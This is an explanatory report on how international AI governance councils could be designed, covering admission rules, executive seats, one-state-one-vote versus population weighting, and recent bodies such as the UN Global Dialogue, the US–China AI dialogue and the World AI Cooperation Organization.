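# Design of International AI Councils: Representation, Voting and Disagreement About Values

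## What international AI councils are and what they decide

An international AI council is a standing body whose members, usually states, meet to assess, coordinate or decide on artificial intelligence (AI). Some councils only publish evidence or host discussions. Researchers have proposed stronger ones that could set safety standards, send inspectors or stop a company from training a dangerous system. No worldwide body has such powers over AI yet.

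The case for an international AI council rests on the fact that AI crosses borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that people can use a model, or suffer from its misuse, in countries that had no say over its development, so a country's regulation may fail even within its own borders. They add that the geopolitical rewards of fast AI development tempt governments to regulate too little. The group, drawn from universities and the AI companies Google DeepMind and OpenAI, leaves open whether the conditions in which such institutions would do the most good will ever exist.

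### How an international organisation is built

An international organisation can be founded by a treaty between states or by a resolution of an existing organisation. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and it can give the new body powers over them. A resolution is quicker because no parliament has to ratify it, but the new body's powers are usually limited in the same way as those of the organisation that created it. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly, for example, can make binding decisions about the UN's own budget and internal affairs, but otherwise it can only make recommendations to governments.

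Writers on AI often use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it has all the usual parts of an international organisation. Its founding treaty is the 1956 Statute. Its General Conference, which meets yearly, is a plenary, an organ in which every member state takes part. Between conferences, a Board of Governors from 35 states makes many of the important decisions. The Board is an executive council, a smaller organ that acts between plenary meetings or holds powers of its own. A secretariat of permanent staff under a director general prepares the papers, runs the inspections and carries out the members' decisions.

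Many international bodies have less structure than a formal organisation. In *International AI Institutions*, a review of the proposals, Maas and Villalobos (2023) distinguish formal organisations such as the World Health Organization, small secretariats that only service a treaty, and informal groups of large economies such as the G7 and G20.

Natorski (2025) concludes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still set the agendas of AI forums, negotiate the texts and decide how to carry them out. Companies, scientists and campaigners attend many of these forums but, according to Natorski, do not share power with governments. Natorski based these conclusions on public documents and on attending UN and military-AI meetings until mid-2025.

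### From advice to binding decisions

Ho and colleagues divide the possible work of AI institutions into research and the spread of technology on one side and rulemaking and enforcement on the other. Maas and Villalobos sort 49 proposals into seven models, including scientific consensus-building, enforcement and joint research. Both schemes classify by purpose. For a study of voting, it is more useful to classify by how far decisions bind governments that disagree with them, because that affects how much an outvoted member can lose.

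Assessing evidence is the council function that binds governments least. The usual precedent, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, aims to inform policy without prescribing it, and a government that dislikes a finding can carry on as before. Voting on evidence can still do some harm, even though outvoted governments remain free to act. Ho and colleagues expect that an expert commission on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) would have to resist attempts to politicise it.

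Hosting talks requires slightly more of members, who must agree on topics, speakers and the next venue. A government that loses a vote on a UN conference's agenda may have to attend a debate it did not want.

Votes on standards begin to affect national law. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts air-safety standards by a two-thirds majority. A state that cannot follow a standard, including one it voted against, may depart from it but must notify the organisation, and so the other members, of the difference. Ho and colleagues name this organisation among the precedents for an AI standards body. Standards with no legal force can matter too, since states do take up informal norms, as Maas and Villalobos point out.

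Inspections put foreign officials inside a member's buildings. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state can demand a short-notice inspection in another. The executive council can call it off as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty, but only if three quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours. That takes 31 of the council's 41 members. If the treaty instead required three quarters to approve an inspection, 11 unwilling members could stop it, so the voting rule can determine whether inspectors get in even when governments' opinions stay the same.

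No council can yet restrict training runs, the long computations that turn data into an AI model, though several draft treaties on superintelligence would create one that could. In 2023, the only controls on AI's inputs that Ho and colleagues could cite were export controls set by national governments: the United States, Japan and the Netherlands keep certain chips and chipmaking machines from China. If a council could vote to lower the limit on computation, a majority could halt a project on which one member's leading company had spent billions. A mistaken vote against lowering it could let a dangerous run finish, and either outcome would be hard to undo.

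A joint AI project would bind its members most closely, since they would pay for it and own it together. At CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory that Ho and colleagues cite as a precedent for shared AI safety research, a council of member states decides the research programme and the budget. The council of a joint frontier AI laboratory would also have to decide what the system is for, who may use it and when to release it, and a member that was outvoted would still own part of the system.

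### The bodies that exist in December 2026

Existing forums cluster at the advisory end of this scale, and few of them vote.

| Forum | Who takes part | Does it take votes? |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Yes, one vote each, when a member asks for a vote |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies, scientists and civil society | No; it does not negotiate |
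| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Experts write its reports; governments do not vote on them |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Mostly wealthy states | Rarely; decisions normally need the agreement of all members |
| G7 and G20 | Large economies | No; leaders agree on a common text |
| AI summits, including those on military AI | Governments that the host invites | No; each government chooses whether to endorse the declaration |
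| US–China AI dialogue | Two states | No published voting rules |

China has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, has drawn up a convention on AI.

The General Assembly is the only body in the table that routinely votes, and the result may have little practical effect. In August 2025 it created the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel by consensus, which means that it adopted the text without a vote because no member formally objected. At the same meeting the United States called for a vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, objecting that the text duplicated other UN work and added little. The United States lost by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations'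 *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The other 59 members did not vote. Losing did not oblige the United States to do anything.

### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance grew out of a 2024 report by an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, which asked for a scientific panel and a regular policy discussion. Member states endorsed both ideas that year in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly put them into effect with a resolution in August 2025. Under the mandate described in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), governments, companies, scientists and civil society meet for two days a year, alongside an existing summit, to exchange practices and discuss the panel's reports. They do not draft treaties. The UN gave the Dialogue no new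 money from its regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and support from existing organisations. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first round.

Six months before the first meeting, Camelli and de Mooij of New York University warned against two days of scripted national statements. They proposed a "roadmap" with six annexes for governments to negotiate, including a common framework for testing frontier models. Governments would have to negotiate these somewhere else or change the present mandate.

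The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states (*Dialogue as Governance*, EJIL:Talk!, 2026). In its opening statement, the UN promised every government an equal seat and developing countries full standing to shape the outcome (*UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, IT-Online, 2026). The large powers give up little by accepting equal standing, because the forum takes no decisions.

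The meeting mostly produced a record of positions. It called for an inclusive and collaborative system of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and the scientific panel presented a report that it had written in three months. The three scholars found a split in the national statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc that speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its joint statement. Japan and Türkiye also omitted human rights from their statements, so the split is not simply between rich and poor countries or between democracies and the rest. Delegations agreed most on universal access to AI technology, and the scholars think the Dialogue could deliver some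 commitments there. They found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

### The US–China talks

The United States and China, which build the most powerful models, have meanwhile begun their own talks. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not set one up. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the dialogue on 20 September after meeting China's economic chief, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said Washington had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

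Both governments confirmed the plan in separate statements after a summit in Washington later that week. The statements use similar wording to describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a next round in or by November, and a communication channel for incidents. They differ on the name. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" throughout.

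Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Triolo gave the example of an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country as a likely trigger. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

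Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also described the agreement more narrowly, as no *major* military operation without a human involved. The difference is large because armies make countless small decisions with software. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so none can settle which version is right. The Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer still. It says Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to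 keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

The lack of voting rules matters less in this dialogue than it would elsewhere, because with two equal members a majority requires both votes, so each government has a veto. The rules would matter more with a third member, since two could then outvote one under majority rule. The dialogue also lacks an agreed text setting out what the two governments have decided.

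### What a charter has to settle

Anyone drafting a charter for a stronger council must first decide who its members are. Camelli and de Mooij cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that the United States, China and the European Union have over half of the world's most powerful data centres, while more than 150 countries have none. A council of all states would give most of its seats to countries that build no frontier AI, but limiting membership to the builders would leave out most of the people affected by the technology.

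It is also unclear whom a member represents. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reported that most other groups put safety first, while governments alone put capacity-building first, which means helping countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. People who write to the UN are not a representative sample of the world's population, but the difference suggests that a council of governments and a council of citizens might start with different priorities.

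How freely members vote is a separate choice. A charter could let them follow their own judgement or have them present positions that others have agreed, as diplomats do when they speak for a group. When the General Assembly created the Dialogue, for example, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, and Denmark's spoke for the European Union.

A council also needs a voting rule, and the early literature gives little help in choosing one. Maas and Villalobos name the choice between consensus and simple majority as one of the key open questions, and leave it largely to later research. The hardest clause to write may be the one on disagreements about values. More evidence can narrow a dispute about how dangerous a model is, but it will help much less when some members want every rule to be based on human rights and others leave human rights out of their statements.

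## Who may join and who gets a seat

Most governments had no part in the prominent early AI initiatives outside the UN. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN advisory body that proposed the Global Dialogue counted participation in seven of these initiatives. The seven members of the G7 took part in all of them, and 118 states took part in none. Only G7 members could have taken part in all seven, because one was a statement by G7 ministers. The 118 are a better measure of exclusion. They make up about three fifths of the UN's members, and most are developing countries. The count leaves out the UN's own work, such as the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics that 193 states adopted at UNESCO.

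### Four admission rules

A council can admit every state, the states of one region, states that share certain values, or states with their own AI capability. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, use these four rules to classify AI institutions and see the main trade-off as between reach and cohesion. Speed also matters, because if a council takes five years to agree on a rule for frontier AI, the models it was written for will be obsolete.

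Open membership gives a council the widest reach. This matters because a company can train a model wherever it can get chips and electricity, so any state outside the council could host work that the members forbid. But open membership also makes the council less cohesive. States that agree on little when they join tend to negotiate slowly and adopt texts general enough for everyone to accept.

Members of regional bodies start with more in common. The European Union was able to pass a binding AI Act because its members had already given it courts and the power to make law. The African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have no comparable powers. The African Union has produced a strategy, and ASEAN has produced a guide. A regional rule affects outsiders only when they want to sell in the region.

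A values test keeps out governments that would dispute the purpose of the rules. The preamble to the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values. A state that did not help draft the convention can join only by invitation, and every existing party must agree to the invitation. This screening lets members write more demanding rules on human rights, but those rules are unlikely to bind China, one of the two leading AI developers. Admission tests also don't predict how a government will behave later. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, after 26 years of membership.

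Admitting only states with advanced AI capability produces the smallest group and probably the one that can act fastest. Some proposals for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence would start with such a group. But it leaves out most states, and its founders must define capability. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty used a cutoff date, defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. A fixed list like that would become outdated much faster in AI. A threshold that states could reach later, such as a quantity of computing power, would reward them for building up to it.

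Charters can also let states join without giving them a part in decisions. Any UN member may join the Antarctic Treaty, but only the 12 founders and states that do substantial research in Antarctica take part in decisions. About half the parties qualify. An AI council could similarly let every state attend and speak but reserve some votes for states that meet a further test, although states that don't meet it might see little reason to join.

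### Where existing AI bodies stand

Guey and colleagues, four of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one in Rio de Janeiro, coded 15 AI governance instruments and institutions in June 2026. They recorded each one's entry rule and scored its breadth of membership from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal). Formalisation scores ran from 0 to 5, with one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined set of members. They also scored, from 0 to 2, how much emphasis each one places on closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries.

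Their main index measures what an institution is for. The group scored how strongly each text stresses certain principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of them:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative result means that a text leans towards rights and safety, and a positive one that it leans towards sovereignty and development.

| Instrument or institution | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
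|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed | Open | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Open | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Open | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
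| OECD AI Principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would fill a gap, because no existing multilateral body combines membership open to any state, no values test and an agenda built around development. The only similar effort they identify is China's own 2023 initiative, which is a declaration rather than an organization. To the objection that the International Telecommunication Union already has universal membership and works on the digital divide, they reply that it is a technical agency rather than a general AI body.

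The position looks less empty in the scores. UNESCO's recommendation has full breadth and an orientation of +1.0, so it too falls on the open, development-minded side unless one draws the line above +1. The formula is also tilted towards that side because it adds three themes and subtracts only two, so a text that stressed all five as strongly as possible would score +1, not 0. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether other coders would give the same scores.

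A bigger weakness is that the study compares a proposal with finished texts. In June 2026 the organization had no treaty, so the group scored China's announcements, while several other scores came from texts that governments had negotiated line by line. Announcements tend to be broad and generous. Guey and colleagues tried to correct for this by judging every institution's orientation from its statement of purpose. This helps only partly, because governments negotiate statements of purpose too.

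### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. For a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Then 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. President Xi Jinping announced the organization's creation the next day, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

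Eight more states soon followed: Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Dominica and Georgia. The list comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing by SESEC, a European standards project in China. SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that these 37 states have nearly half of the world's people and land. But they have only about two fifths of the world's people, and over 40 percent of those people live in China.

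By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government then accepted it by decree. Until the agreement takes effect, "founding member" means signatory. It needs three ratifications, and China's and Russia's make two. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but gives the same date for Russia's decree, so it may apply only to the decree. China said in November that it was still preparing the organization for full operation, but members have apparently begun to meet. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing, at which Iran proposed a department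 for AI ethics.

The agreement creates only two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, explains in a commentary on the text that the Council decides by consensus if it can and by vote if it cannot. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies and admit observers. It sets each member's annual contribution based on the payment classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency. Companies and individuals may also give money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organization's purposes.

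In June, Guey and colleagues gave the organization 1 out of 5 for formalisation and wrote that nobody had settled who would pay or who would decide. The agreement now provides for all five features, so on paper the organization would score as high as the EU AI Act. In practice it is much less complete, because it has not yet settled its leadership.

The orientation score might also change. One of the agreement's four purposes is to address AI's risks together and promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI. A new coding could therefore move the organization closer to the middle, depending on how much weight the original coding gave to safety. Breadth is harder to judge because the score of 1.00 describes who may join, while the 38 signatories are only a fifth of the UN's members.

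Guey and colleagues also made predictions that the signatures can begin to test. They expected members to come mainly from developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, and they have. The Business Times' *Waico* noted that no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the first 29 to sign, and none of the next eight belongs to either. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group that mostly advanced economies founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. The overlap is small, but Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both, which shows that a state does not have to choose between them.

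The remaining prediction was that the organization would set no political condition for entry. The agreement is open to all states and lists no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. Members could therefore reject an applicant for political reasons without a written values test. The Council has not yet had to decide a hard case. An application from the United States might be one, and in November China's ambassador in Washington invited the country to apply, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

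### Why states found rival bodies

States that dislike an institution's rules can try to change them from inside, but the states that benefit from those rules can often block the change. With enough members and money, the dissatisfied states can found another institution with rules that suit them better. Political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane named this competitive regime creation in a 2014 article, and Guey and colleagues apply the idea to the Shanghai organization. The new body can help its founders even if it achieves little, because the older one may offer better terms to keep its members.

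The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a well-known example. In 2010 the members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to give China and other emerging economies a larger share of the votes, but the United States Congress took until December 2015 to approve the change. China proposed the bank in 2013, and it opened in January 2016. Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined as founders although Washington had urged its allies not to. No US allies have broken with Washington in this way to join the Shanghai organization. The bank could offer European governments a share in its capital and their companies a chance at contracts, while the benefits of the AI organization go mainly to countries that lack the technology.

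It is also debatable how far the AI organization is a rival. China was already a member of the UN and the G20 and had signed the declaration of the first AI summit in 2023, so exclusion alone cannot explain the project. Guey and colleagues think it is best described as a forum where developing countries agree on a position and then present it elsewhere.

Experts in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Central European research institute CEIAS, disagree about how much the organization will shape AI rules. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 thinks China can use it to make its state-centred approach seem normal, so that members then promote that approach in more influential bodies. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, thinks the organization mostly repackages projects that China already ran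 with individual countries, and that Chinese standards are more likely to spread with Chinese models and infrastructure than through the organization's documents. Both accounts could be true of different members, and the organization has done too little so far to show which is more accurate.

### One body or several

AI governance is divided among rival bodies. Guey and colleagues cite an inventory of more than a hundred AI governance institutions, with no hierarchy and only a weak division of labour among them. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) regard this fragmentation as an obstacle to managing AI's risks and call for a framework centred on the UN. The World Internet Conference, based in Beijing, convened their group, which included Chinese state institutes and technology companies as well as foreign academics.

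The case for one central council is partly practical. A small foreign ministry can send someone to one meeting but not to thirty. Companies would face one set of tests rather than several that conflict. Governments would also find it harder to choose the forum with the weakest rules. If members want to restrict dangerous training runs, the restriction has to cover every state that could host one. Two rival councils with different limits would encourage developers to move to states with the looser limits.

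A universal council may take years to negotiate, and members may weaken its rules to bring in reluctant states. If the design turns out badly, members will find it hard to replace. Several separate bodies can try different approaches at once, and a deadlock in one need not stop the others. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared the two structures in a 2020 article and concluded that fragmentation has real costs but also lets competing forums experiment and adapt.

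The harm from overlapping councils depends on what they are supposed to do. Running two training programmes for officials wastes some money, while two scientific reports can check each other. Overlap does much more damage when councils set binding limits, because the least strict one may set the level for everyone. States could therefore keep several forums for advice and training and still need a single agreement on the most dangerous systems. Including the United States and China in that agreement would matter far more than getting all 193 UN member states to sign it.

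### Filling an executive council

Membership gives a state a place in the plenary, but a large council will probably leave urgent decisions to a smaller organ. The Shanghai organization instead seats all its members in the Council. According to Magliveras, the only elected post the agreement describes there is the chair, and members must give "due regard to equitable geographical distribution" when they elect one. Seating everyone may work with 38 members, but a council of 150 could not easily assemble to consider a training run already under way.

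Permanent seats are the simplest way to keep powerful states involved. The UN Security Council has had five permanent members since 1945. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, with a fixed number from each region, and none can serve two terms in a row. Any change to the permanent seats needs the approval of all five permanent members, which is a large part of why India and Brazil still don't have one. Founders of an AI council who gave permanent seats to the states that lead AI development today would be betting that the same states will still lead in twenty years.

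The International Atomic Energy Agency ties some Board seats to capability without naming any state. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members that are among the most advanced in nuclear technology, either worldwide or in their region. The General Conference elects the other 22, with shares for each region. States can therefore gain seats as their technology advances, and others have a regular chance to serve. But the Board's current members judge who is advanced, and they have an interest in choosing themselves. A charter for an AI council could reduce this discretion by specifying a measure of capability, such as installed computing power, and when to measure it again.

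Elections give the wider membership more control, including over large states. Members of the International Civil Aviation Organization elect its 36-seat council every three years, with separate groups of seats for states that matter most to air transport, states that provide the most facilities for it, and regions that would otherwise have no seat. Russia lost its seat in the 2022 election, after it invaded Ukraine, despite its large aviation industry. Members of an AI organization could likewise vote a state off the council to punish it for breaking the rules. They might also vote out a state they needed to restrain, which would then have less reason to cooperate.

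A council can also reserve some regional seats for the most capable states. On the 41-member executive council of the chemical weapons treaty, Africa has nine seats, Asia nine, Eastern Europe five, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and the Western group ten. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. Each region must give some of its seats, 16 across the council, to its states with the most important chemical industries. A similar rule for AI would bring in the state with the strongest AI development in each region, even where no state in the region builds frontier AI.

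Strict rotation treats all members alike, but in a large council each member's turn comes rarely. If 193 states took turns in 15 seats for two years each, a state would serve about once every 26 years. The IMF avoids such gaps by having most states share a seat. Its 25 executive directors represent 191 members, so every government is always represented, although its director may speak for more than 20 countries with different interests.

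### What a seat is worth without experts

At the launch in Shanghai, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". A seat gives a state the right to see the papers, speak, make proposals and vote. To use those rights well, the state needs people who understand the papers. Suppose a council is voting on whether to lower the limit on computation in a training run. A delegate would have to know roughly what models can do at each level of computation, and how quickly better methods are reducing the amount they need. Few of the more than 150 countries without a leading data centre are likely to employ many people who have worked with systems of that size.

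A delegate without advisers can still follow a regional bloc, rely on the secretariat or trade the vote for something else. The vote counts as much as any other, so larger states will want it. But the government casting it may be unable to tell whether the decision is good for its people.

Some members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) cannot afford a permanent office in Geneva, where it meets, and many more lack trade lawyers. In 2001 a group of states founded the Advisory Centre on WTO Law, a separate body that gives developing countries legal advice and represents them in disputes at reduced rates. An AI council could fund a similar technical office, with engineers who work for the states that ask for help and not for the council's secretariat.

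The Shanghai organization makes training one of its main tasks, and Xi has announced AI courses and seminars for developing countries. These may give some governments their first real expertise. Caster worries that whoever trains officials and builds their networks also gradually shapes what they regard as good practice. A state that learned to evaluate models entirely from one large power would be better able to use its seat, but less likely to notice when that power's methods were wrong. An advisory office with several funders and staff from many countries would reduce that dependence and would cost far less than a frontier training run.

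## Whether a seat stands for a state or for people

In the UN General Assembly, India and Tuvalu have one vote each. India has 1.48 billion people and Tuvalu about 9,400, according to Worldometer's *Population by country*, which uses UN estimates for 2026. Per person, Tuvalu's vote weighs about 158,000 times as much as India's. The founders of an AI council would have to decide whether a seat stands for a state, which makes this disparity normal, or for people, which makes it absurd.

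### The case for states

The UN Charter of 1945 opens with "We the peoples of the United Nations", but governments signed it and hold the seats. Article 2 bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", and Article 18 gives each member one vote in the General Assembly. Sovereign equality means that no state has legal authority over another, whatever their size. The principle clearly protects a state's right to stay out of a treaty, but less clearly entitles members to equal votes, since the same Charter gives five states a veto in the Security Council.

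A more practical argument is that governments can carry out what they vote for. Enforcing a limit on training runs would take officials to license data centres, courts to fine companies that ignored the limit, and customs officers to stop smuggled chips. A private citizen with a seat on the council controls none of these. Responsibility is also clearer when states vote, because if a government supports a limit and then lets a company exceed it, the other members know whom to confront.

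Small peoples have their own reason to prefer one vote per state. Iceland has 402,000 people and its own language. If votes were allotted by population, it would have about one vote in 20,600, so larger members would have little reason to bargain with it over, say, how well AI models handle Icelandic. With one vote per state, Iceland could offer its vote on other issues in exchange for support on this one.

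John Rawls gave this side its best-known philosophical defence in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He asked which principles representatives would choose for international relations if they did not know how large, rich or powerful their own society was. Each representative acts for a whole people, whereas in Rawls's theory of justice within one country the representatives act for individual citizens. Rawls thought they would agree that peoples should respect one another's independence, keep treaties, honour human rights and treat each other as equal parties to agreements.

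Rawls started with peoples partly for the sake of toleration. He thought that liberal countries should cooperate with "decent" societies, even those that do not regard their members as free and equal citizens. A decent society leaves its neighbours in peace, respects basic human rights and consults its members through some recognised procedure.

Because of this condition, Rawls's argument does not justify the General Assembly as it stands, since seats there go to whichever government represents a state, including governments that consult nobody. Rawls also accepted that organisations might give large and small peoples unequal roles where this served purposes they all shared.

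### The case for individuals

Thomas Pogge's 1992 article *Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty* defines cosmopolitanism by three claims: individual human beings are the ultimate units of moral concern, all of them have that status equally, and everyone, not just their compatriots, has to respect it. On this view, states matter only because of what they do for people. That makes it hard to explain why a state of 9,400 people should have as much say as one of 1.48 billion.

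In *Rawlsian Global Justice* (2000), Andrew Kuper used Rawls's own method to argue, against Rawls, that the representatives should act for persons from the start. Rawls's imaginary example of a decent country, Kazanistan, allows only Muslims to hold high political office. Someone who did not know where they would live might turn out to be a Christian in Kazanistan, so they would have little reason to let its government vote on their behalf. Rawls answered cosmopolitans that a global scheme built on individual rights would in effect require every society to become liberal. That answer protects a society's right to differ from others more than it protects people who differ from the rest of their society.

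Elected governments also speak for fewer people than they claim to. Labour won Britain's 2024 election with 34 percent of the vote and gained control of all of Britain's votes in international bodies. Minorities spread over several countries can be outvoted in every one. Perhaps 30 million Kurds live mainly in Türkiye, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and they have no delegate of their own at the UN. A council of UN members would also leave out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan has 23 million people, more than 133 UN members have.

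Defenders of seats for states can answer that individuals cannot enforce anything. Cosmopolitans can accept this and say that people should choose the rules while states enforce them. Most European Union laws need approval from both a directly elected parliament and the member governments, which then do most of the enforcing. But the EU's members took decades to build this arrangement. Any effective limit on frontier AI would have to include the United States and China, which have shown no interest in anything similar.

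### Counting states and counting people

The world has 8.30 billion people in 2026, according to *All countries*, a table from INED, the French demographic institute. Adding up Worldometer's population figures for the 193 UN members shows how much counting states differs from counting people.

| Group of UN members | What it could do with one vote each | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
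| 65 smallest | Block a two-thirds majority | 78 million | 0.9% |
| 97 smallest | Pass a decision by simple majority | 285 million | 3.4% |
| 129 smallest | Pass a decision by two thirds | 727 million | 8.8% |
| 7 largest | Neither pass nor block anything | 4.24 billion | 51% |

The 97 smallest members combined have slightly fewer people than Indonesia, and the 65 smallest have fewer than Germany. Switzerland, Eritrea, Singapore and Nauru are all among the 97 and have little reason to vote together, so the table shows the extremes the rule allows and does not predict how members would vote.

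Weighting votes by population would shift power to a few governments. India and China together would have 35 percent of the votes. With the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, they could outvote the other 186 members.

Even if votes were weighted by population, each government would still cast all its country's votes as a block. If a bare majority in each of the seven largest states supported a proposal and everybody else in the world opposed it, the proposal would pass with the support of about 26 percent of humanity. Under one state, one vote, bare majorities in the 97 smallest states could pass a proposal with the support of less than 2 percent. Weighting by population greatly reduces this distortion but does not remove it, because each country's minority is still counted as supporting the majority's side. Giving votes in proportion to the square root of population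 would fall somewhere in between.

### How much values differ within countries

A single national vote would represent a country's people well if nearly all of them held the same values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, tested this with three datasets, one covering students and teachers in 67 countries and the others using representative samples from 19 European countries and from 62 countries worldwide. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Conformity was the only value on which each country seemed to have its own shared view.

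Researchers can also measure the distance between two groups directly:

cultural distance = variation between the groups ÷ total variation

The result is 0 if both groups have the same average answers, and 1 if all the variation is between them. When Muthukrishna and colleagues compared the United States and China with other countries, they got values from 0.10 to 0.20, according to *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*. So at least 80 percent of the variation was within countries. Groups within a single country differed by up to 0.12, about as much as some pairs of countries.

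Nationality is still strongly linked to people's values. In *Machine Learning Culture*, Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025) trained models to tell which of two countries a person came from, using answers to up to 189 questions from the World Values Survey. Guessing would be right half the time. The models were right 95.5 percent of the time on average when they compared the United States with 59 other countries, and 97.8 percent for China.

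These findings are compatible because small differences add up. Suppose that 60 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another agree with each of 100 unrelated statements. One answer would be enough to guess a person's country correctly 60 percent of the time, and all 100 would raise that to about 98 percent. But if the first country had to cast one vote on any of the statements, it would still overrule 40 percent of its people. A council decides one proposal at a time, so the overlap between countries on each question matters more than how easily a model can recognise an American from 189 answers.

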